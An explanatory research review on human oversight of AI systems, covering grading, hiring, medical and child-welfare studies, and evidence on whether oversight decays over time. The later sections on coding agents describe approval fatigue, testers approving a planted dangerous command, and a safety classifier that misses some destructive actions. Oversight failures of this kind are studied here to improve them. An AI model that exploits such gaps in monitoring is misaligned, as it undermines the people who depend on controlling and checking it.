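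In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou said that an AI's harsh grade is harder to overrule than a colleague's because when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence". The data support this only weakly. The researchers asked teachers about the grader's ability after they had graded, and on average the teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. The effect was largest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups were uncertain.

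Teachers at work might miss more errors because real grading rarely comes with a checklist. But they might also read the work more carefully because a student's future depends on the grade. Every grade in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment can't show how often teachers would have changed a correct grade to a wrong one.

### Professionals who often ignored the AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, its in-house research service, studied whether human oversight stops an AI from discriminating. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, describe an experiment in three steps:

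1. They recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. These people added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for doing a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back.
2. They used the results to train AI models that recommended applicants. A "generic" version took gender and nationality into account, and strongly favored men and slightly favored Germans. A "fair" version left both out.
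3. They asked 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen did in step 1.

The professionals knew which AI they had. The researchers told those with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The warning had no visible effect, since the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

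The professionals didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Yet the generic AI changed the outcome. Professionals who worked alone tended to favor women, while those with the generic AI discriminated against women. With the fair AI, the gender gap disappeared, but the bias by nationality remained.

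These overseers often overruled the AI but still let the discrimination through, partly because they weren't using their overrules to correct it. Their own preferences for certain kinds of applicant affected their choices just as much with an AI as without one. They also earned no more with an AI than without one, although most would have earned significantly more by always following it.

The experiment gave participants little reason to correct the bias. It paid them for picking applicants who performed well, and the generic AI predicted performance somewhat better than the fair one did, so correcting discrimination could cost them money. Reviewers may face similar conflicts in real workplaces. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants discussed such conflicts and put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule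 an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. Sterz and colleagues' condition of fitting intentions covers the problem of conflicting incentives, which reviewers would still face if they were better at spotting errors.

### Explanations that make people check less

A common proposal for improving oversight is to have the AI explain itself. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Narrative AI Advantage?* with 228 people screening entries for MIT Solve, a program that funds projects with a social purpose. The 48 entries were real proposals for improving access to health care. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and others saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

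Screeners with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. When the AI gave a rationale, screeners followed it 12 points more often on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgment, but no more often on objective criteria, which they could check against facts. In recordings of mouse movements, screeners who clicked more while considering an AI's objection on an objective criterion were more likely to overrule it, which suggests that the extra clicks were a sign of checking.

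According to Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a later version of the study compared the screeners' decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Bare recommendations improved the decisions. Adding a rationale made screeners follow the AI more often without improving their decisions, because they also followed it when it wrongly rejected a promising project. The rationale therefore lowered the hit rate. The panel's opinion is only a stand-in for the truth, since nobody yet knows which projects would have worked.

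A rationale of this kind gives the reviewer more to read but little information about the project beyond what is in the application. Lane and colleagues point out that a language model produces its verdict and its reasons by the same process of generating plausible text, so the reasons don't reveal how it reached the verdict.

The effects were similar for expert and non-expert screeners. But the study counted people as experts if they worked for MIT Solve, sponsored it or reviewed for it, so they may not have known much about the health problem in a given entry. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes an experiment on skin disease in which medical training did make a difference. Researchers showed images and AI diagnoses to primary care clinicians and to people without medical training. The untrained group became more accurate with AI help,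 largely by deferring to it. They believed a language model's explanations whether these were right or wrong, and found vague ones more convincing. Wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, who did best when they saw the AI's prediction without an explanation.

### When a person and an AI do better together

The screening and skin-disease experiments each cover one task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than a hundred studies in a 2024 meta-analysis, which Wilson and colleagues summarize. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. By that comparison, the combinations did worse on decision-making tasks and better on tasks that involved creating something. They also did worse where the AI alone was better than the people alone, and better where it wasn't.

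AI can improve people's work even when the meta-analysis counts the result as a loss. For example, a doctor might improve from 80% to 85% with the help of an AI that scores 90% alone. But when the AI is the stronger of the two, oversight should be judged against the AI alone, because that comparison shows what the reviewer adds.

*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, gives an example that helps explain the pattern. A diagnostic program called DocBot is right 90% of the time, and the doctor who reviews it is right 80% of the time. Suppose each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the two make mistakes independently. In 100 cases, DocBot makes 10 errors. A doctor who overrules it at every disagreement would correct 8 of them but introduce 18 new ones among the 90 cases DocBot got right, leaving 20 errors instead of 10.

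| In 100 cases | DocBot 90% right, doctor 80% | DocBot 80% right, doctor 90% |
|---|---|---|
| **Errors without review** | 10 | 20 |
| **Corrected by the doctor** | 8 | 18 |
| **Spoiled by the doctor** | 18 | 8 |
| **Errors after review** | 20 | 10 |

The doctor has a hit rate of 80% in the first column but still doubles the number of errors. To improve on DocBot, the doctor would have to recognize which 8 of the 26 disagreements are cases where DocBot is wrong. Knowing something about a particular patient might help with that, but the doctor's general confidence in their own skill does not.

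In the second column, if the doctor overrules DocBot at every disagreement, the pair makes the same 10 errors the doctor would make alone. To do better, the doctor has to defer to DocBot in some of the 8 cases where it is right. Vaccaro and colleagues' result suggests that people do this fairly often when they outperform the system. Perhaps people who know a task well are also better at judging when someone else is right.

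Wilson and colleagues conclude that improving a model may lead to worse outcomes once people are involved. That could happen, but the meta-analysis compares different tasks and systems, so it doesn't show that upgrading one system would make its reviewers harmful. It also averages results from many arrangements, including some in which the person could check the AI only by thinking again.

### The child-welfare hotline

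The best evidence that reviewers can catch errors on the job comes from a child abuse and neglect hotline. Its staff decide which reports need a closer look, and a program gives them a score for the risk to the child. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied what happened after the hotline adopted the program.

The score on the screen was wrong for some reports. *The State of AI Ethics Report*, which summarized the study in October 2020, explains that the program was miscalculating information about families' earlier contact with child-welfare services. The fault created a test that an ethics board would not have approved, in which staff made real decisions about children while seeing some correct and some incorrect scores.

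De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the staff paid attention to the program, since their decisions changed once they had it. But they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even where overruling the program required a supervisor's approval. That requirement might have discouraged them from correcting errors.

The staff had an advantage because they could look up the family's correct history in the agency's records. They may also have learned things from callers that no database contained. They could see that a score didn't fit the family without knowing that the program had a fault.

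The staff were less likely to follow a wrong score than a right one, so they could tell the two apart to some extent, as Maya can and Tom can't, but they may not have caught most of the errors. A wrong score also doesn't necessarily mean a wrong decision, because a family with a miscalculated score might need a visit anyway. And the study was limited to one program at one agency, where the staff had access to the records and permission to disagree.

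### Does knowing more explain who catches errors?

The hotline staff had information that the program had failed to use. In the hiring experiment, the researchers gave the professionals and the AI the same facts about each applicant. Overruling helped at the hotline but not in the hiring experiment, which is consistent with the idea that it helps mainly when reviewers know something the system doesn't.

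Comparing two such different settings proves little, but *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly in an experiment that varied what professional radiologists knew when they judged a case. Contextual information that the AI lacked improved their performance, but on average the AI's predictions did not.

The radiologists made two mistakes when combining the AI's prediction with their own reading. They gave the prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their reading, although both came from the same image. An invented example shows the effect of the second mistake. A radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of pneumonia, then sees a shadow on the X-ray that is four times as likely if the patient has it. That raises the chance to 50%. The AI then flags the image, and its flags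 are also four times as likely in patients with pneumonia. The chance should rise to 80% if the flag was based on something else in the image, but stay at 50% if it was based on the same shadow. A radiologist who treats the flag as independent will go to 80% in both cases and feel that the AI has confirmed the diagnosis.

*A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (Zewe, 2026) describes mathematical work at MIT that supports a similar conclusion about people and AI systems in general. A team can do worse with AI help if the person doesn't realize that the AI is repeating what they already believe, especially if that belief is wrong. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that people in an online fact-checking experiment, like radiologists, gave too little weight to AI predictions. This was mainly because they were overconfident about their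 own evidence. They also made less effort when the AI was confident.

The other studies fit the explanation less neatly:

| Reviewers | What they knew that the system didn't use | Did they catch its errors? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotline staff** | The family's correct history | To some extent |
| **Clinicians judging skin disease** | No extra facts about the patient, but medical training | Usually not misled |
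| **Hiring and lending professionals** | Nothing about the applicants | No, they passed on its bias |
| **MIT Solve screeners with a rationale** | Probably little, since they judged the same application | Less often than with a bare recommendation |
| **Teachers with a checklist** | Everything needed to work out the fair grade | Only in part |

The clinicians saw the same images as the AI, so extra facts can't have helped them, but they could interpret the images independently. "Information the system lacks" therefore has to include the skill to notice what the system missed in the same evidence. This broader definition makes the explanation more plausible but harder to disprove, because anyone who catches an error must in some sense have known something the system didn't.

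The teachers are a real exception. They had everything they needed to find the fair grade, but many still stayed near the wrong one. Knowledge seems necessary for a high hit rate, but not enough. The reviewer also has to treat the system's answer as a claim to check, and have the time and motive to check it.

If this is right, making everyone review everything is a poor use of reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence properly, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working without it. For oversight, this would mean sending people the cases in which they are likely to know something relevant. But a system can't easily identify those cases; the program at the hotline, for example, did not detect that its scores were wrong.

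Most of the knowledge that lets someone correct a system would also make them a good source of information for it. Meehl's broken leg is useful to a forecaster whether the doctor reports it or acts on it. Where such knowledge follows a pattern, a system can learn it from the recommendations people overrule. Workers in the Chinese retailer Alibaba's warehouses could ignore software that recommended box sizes. Researchers predicted which recommendations the workers were more likely than not to overrule, and changed those. According to *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022), the workers then departed from the recommendations 19.3% less often and packing time fell by 4.5%. The workers had in effect become sensors for the software, because their refusals revealed where its advice didn't suit the job. The shorter packing time suggests that many of those refusals had been reasonable,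 though workers may have saved some of that time because they no longer had to find a different box.

Reporting what they knew would not have been enough for the hotline staff. The agency's records already contained the correct family history, but the program was miscalculating it, so the score could have stayed the same even if a worker had supplied the history again. Until someone repaired the program, the staff could protect a child from a wrong score only by overruling it.

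## Whether people's authority shrinks as a system settles in

The hotline staff followed wrong scores less often than right ones, but that doesn't show whether they would still do so after ten years with the program. Drift is a change over time, so a study has to observe the same role at least twice to show it. The study would have to find that people had real authority at first and less later, even though their formal right to overrule the system stayed the same.

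Suppose Maya, the imaginary insurance reviewer who corrected 40 of the software's 50 errors, checks another 1,000 claims two years later. If the software again makes 50 errors that are just as hard to spot, and she corrects only 15, she has lost real authority. She has also lost real authority if she corrects 40 but her manager reverses 30 of those corrections.

Other changes can look like drift. Maya may overrule the software less because it has improved or because she now gets easier claims. A department may overrule it less on average because hurried reviewers have replaced careful ones. An employer may openly decide that reviewers should supervise the software differently. Some workers never had any authority to lose. Waymo's remote assistants could not overrule a car even on their first day, and the people who run errands for agents on RentAHuman never had a say in the agents' plans.

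### More automatic approval and more interruptions

The largest set of usage data comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of its coding agent, Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

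Decay could produce this pattern if users tire of reading prompts, turn them off, and then step in only when something has visibly gone wrong. The change of method that Anthropic sees, from approving each step to monitoring the work, could also produce it. Part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect the product's settings, since Claude Code started everyone on manual approval at the time.

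Users who interrupt an agent are using their power to stop it, but often only to tell it something. They most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32% of cases). In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. Anthropic doesn't break these reasons down by experience, so the additional interruptions could be for any reason.

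Counting interruptions per turn may also make experienced users look more watchful than they are. Suppose a new user's turns contain 10 actions each and an experienced user's contain 30. A new user who interrupts 5% of turns interrupts once every 200 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9% of turns interrupts once every 333.

The agent starts many of the exchanges itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than people's interruptions did. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 12% to get a password or other access, and 11% to ask for approval. People exercise some authority over the work when they pick an approach, but not when they only supply a password.

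The people who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start. Among Anthropic's employees, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. So people may intervene less because the agent needs less help. But neither set of figures includes the mistakes that users let through, so nobody can tell from them whether the users were supervising or had stopped paying attention.

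### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve, and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. The two numbers may come from different samples, so the rise is not evidence of drift. A very high approval rate is also reasonable if nearly all the prompts are for harmless commands. Users rejected 39% of the whole plans the agent presented, which fits the view that people save their objections for larger decisions.

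The August article also describes an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

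Unlike the usage data, this experiment counts missed errors at different points in the work, but it still falls short of the standard for drift. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers weren't protecting their own code. Tiredness within a session may also pass by the next morning, whereas drift would last. About five in six testers approved the command even early on, so most of the failure had little to do with decay.

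Anthropic responded by taking most approvals away from users. In *auto mode*, a classifier (a second AI model) checks the agent's riskier actions and blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it missed.

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. Manual prompts return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, or if the user changes the setting. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user has gone from a gate to a switch. Cursor, a competing coding tool, has a similar mode, in which only about 7% of chats lead to an interruption.

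Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer approvals, which is a reason for caution here too. It was also less confident in its earlier article, which reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions. In that article, Anthropic advised against using the classifier to replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

The company changed the rules openly, so the new default isn't drift. But one of the company's reasons was that users approved prompts carelessly. Users who did read their prompts have also lost them, unless they turn them back on.

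### The same reviewers over seven months

Open-source software provides a longer record of the same people at work. On the code-sharing site GitHub, an AI agent can submit a *pull request*, a proposed change that a human reviewer may approve, comment on or send back for changes. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from AI agents between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last, demands for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and the average number of comments on the code fell by 22%.

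The reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same repositories fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests weren't getting shorter either. Approval of those pull requests rose more with a reviewer's experience than with the calendar date, which counts against the agents simply having got better over those months. But reviewers who also give the agents their tasks may learn which tasks the agents do well, which would be another innocent explanation for the rise.

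Yu and colleagues favor habituation as the explanation, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. This evidence is weaker than it looks because an approval usually needs fewer comments than a refusal. Comments would therefore fall as approvals rose, even if people read as carefully as before.

A follow-up on the same data weakens the case further. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, analyzed 10,104 comments to see whether they had become emptier over time. Late comments were as varied and as technically specific as early ones, and about as likely to contain a question or a concrete request (71% compared with 73%). Someone who had stopped reading the code would probably write vaguer comments. But the comments can't show how carefully people read the code they approved without commenting.

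An invented calculation shows why the missing information matters so much. Suppose 14 of every 100 early pull requests had a serious flaw and reviewers caught 80% of these, which would give the observed 11.2 demands for changes. The later figure of 5.6 could then arise in two ways:

| Per 100 pull requests | Flawed | Share caught | Sent back | Flaws missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Early reviews** | 14 | 80% | 11.2 | 2.8 |
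| **Late reviews, if the code improved** | 7 | 80% | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| **Late reviews, if attention declined** | 14 | 40% | 5.6 | 8.4 |

The GitHub study meets the first half of the standard because it observes the same people at two times, with the same right to refuse at both. It can't meet the second half without a count of the flaws that were there.

### Insurance reviewers and nurses

Employers can keep a reviewer's formal authority in place while discouraging its use. A lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth centers on whether this happened. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth has a program, nH Predict, that projects how long patients will need care after leaving the hospital. The insurer's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims. Patients and families of deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the company instead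 used the program to deny care.

According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set clinical staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the program's projection. If that goal applied to each patient, it would leave about five hours of leeway on a 20-day stay. A reviewer who gave one patient ten extra days would have to take ten days from others if the goal applied to the average. Either way, the goal could limit reviewers' authority without removing their right to disagree with the program.

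UnitedHealth rejects this account. A spokesperson for Optum, its health-services business, said the program is a guide for planning care and isn't used to decide coverage, as Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

The court has not decided who is right. It dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith go ahead. In March, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) deferred the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. In September, as Wendell Potter (2026) noted in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, social media posts were presenting the story as news and giving the program a 90% error rate, a figure that is not a court finding.

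The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026, to ask to represent everyone affected. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027.

The March order cites one before-and-after comparison. A US Senate investigation reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That is a serious warning sign, but it can't show whether reviewers lost authority gradually as they used the program. A stricter company policy could also have raised the denial rate.

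The lawsuit may produce better evidence. The court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents from January 2017 onward on its policies and training, and from November 2017 onward on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommend care. These could show whether the staff became less free to depart from a projection over time.

In *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, patients allege that a program picked out claims and doctors at the insurer Cigna then signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputes this. Even if the allegation is true, signing without review is evidence that the doctors' authority shrank over time only if the same doctors had once judged the claims properly.

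The case of Melissa Beebe, the Sacramento nurse who needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert, is also a poor example of drift because it is a single incident. Hospitals could look for drift by counting how often nurses request such overrides each year and how often physicians grant them. If requests fell while the alerts remained just as unreliable, nurses would probably have given up on a power they still formally had.

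### Measured loss of skill

The best-known attempt to measure the loss of skill that Bainbridge feared comes from four clinics in Poland that introduced an AI program to mark suspicious growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers only examinations that doctors carried out without the program. In the three months before its introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients.

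If the patients were comparable, that means about six more people in every hundred went home with an undetected growth. But patients in this observational study were not randomly assigned to the two periods or to examination with or without AI, so the later group may have had fewer adenomas to find. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would grow, level off or reverse with practice.

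The study measures how well doctors work alone, which is only part of overseeing an AI. A doctor who finds fewer growths unaided may also be worse at noticing one that the program has missed, but the researchers didn't test this. Much of the other research on skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues cite is also indirect, covering effects such as weaker critical thinking and, in one early study of people who wrote essays with AI, lower brain connectivity. These findings make drift more plausible, but they don't show that anyone has lost control of a decision.

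### A planned move from approval to supervision

Some organizations intend to stop having people approve individual actions. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including banking, defense, cars and aviation. Nearly all treated human approval as the current default, and many expected to move toward monitoring and occasional intervention. A consultant on underwater robots for the energy industry wanted to keep people in the loop at first, then "incrementally release the human" as confidence grew.

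The same consultant described a case where this went too fast. Engineers gave a $5 million robot more autonomy without repeating the usual tests. During a trial in a controlled environment, the robot went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

If these plans go ahead, overrule rates will fall even if everyone stays alert, because people will no longer see most decisions before they take effect. Some practitioners also worried whether their colleagues could check the AI's work. One in financial analytics told Bosch and colleagues that AI makes senior engineers more productive but junior ones less effective, because they don't understand enough to check its output. Others described colleagues who had stopped thinking problems through and could no longer judge the AI's answers. These are impressions from a single round of interviews, so they can't establish a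 trend.

An architect who works on military surveillance systems said that national law makes humans responsible for lethal decisions, which rules out letting the system act while a person only monitors it. The architect saw the law, not the technology, as the obstacle, and expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict.

Such a law would make drift easier to detect, because when people must keep approving every decision, a fall in the share of errors they catch can't be due to a new method of supervision.

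### What a decisive study would record

None of this evidence meets the whole standard:

| Evidence | Same role at two times? | Counts the system's errors that people missed? |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code usage** | Partly, since it compares users by experience | No |
| **Planted dangerous commands** | Partly, since it compares different testers within a session | Yes |
| **GitHub reviews** | Yes | No |
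| **UnitedHealth's denial rates** | Before and after the program arrived | No |
| **The nurse's sepsis alert** | No | No |
| **Colonoscopies in Poland** | Yes, but only for work without AI | No |
| **Interviews with practitioners** | No | No |

A better study would combine the long observation of the GitHub research with the planted errors of Anthropic's experiment. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers begin when an organization introduces a system, and write down what its reviewers have the right to do. They check at each later stage that this hasn't changed.
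2. In the first month, and again after six, 12 and 24 months, they plant minor and serious errors among the real cases, along with cases in which the system is known to be right. They draw each batch at random from one pool, so that later errors are no harder than earlier ones.
3. At each stage, newly trained reviewers get the same planted cases as the veterans.
4. Where people supervise an agent instead of approving its actions, the researchers plant errors in work that is under way and record whether anyone stops it in time.
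5. They follow every overrule to see whether it stands, whether a manager reverses it, and whether the reviewer suffers for it.

Comparing veterans with newcomers separates the effect of long use from other causes. If both groups miss more errors in the second year, the likely cause is something they share, such as a heavier workload or a worse screen. If only the veterans do, long use is the better explanation. If the veterans let more minor errors pass but stop serious ones as reliably as before, they have probably changed their method without losing control.

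The fifth step matters because a test that measured only attention would not show whether managers had begun to reverse people's decisions to overrule the system, or to give poor ratings to the people who made them.

The study would need many reviewers. If one in 100 cases is a planted error, someone who checks 200 cases a week sees 26 of them in three months. A drop from 21 caught in one quarter to 16 in a later one could easily be bad luck. The same drop across 50 reviewers would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

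The planted errors must also do no harm. Anthropic avoided harm by changing only the text of the prompt. An insurer that planted wrongful denials would have to stop each one before it reached the patient, even if the reviewer had approved it.
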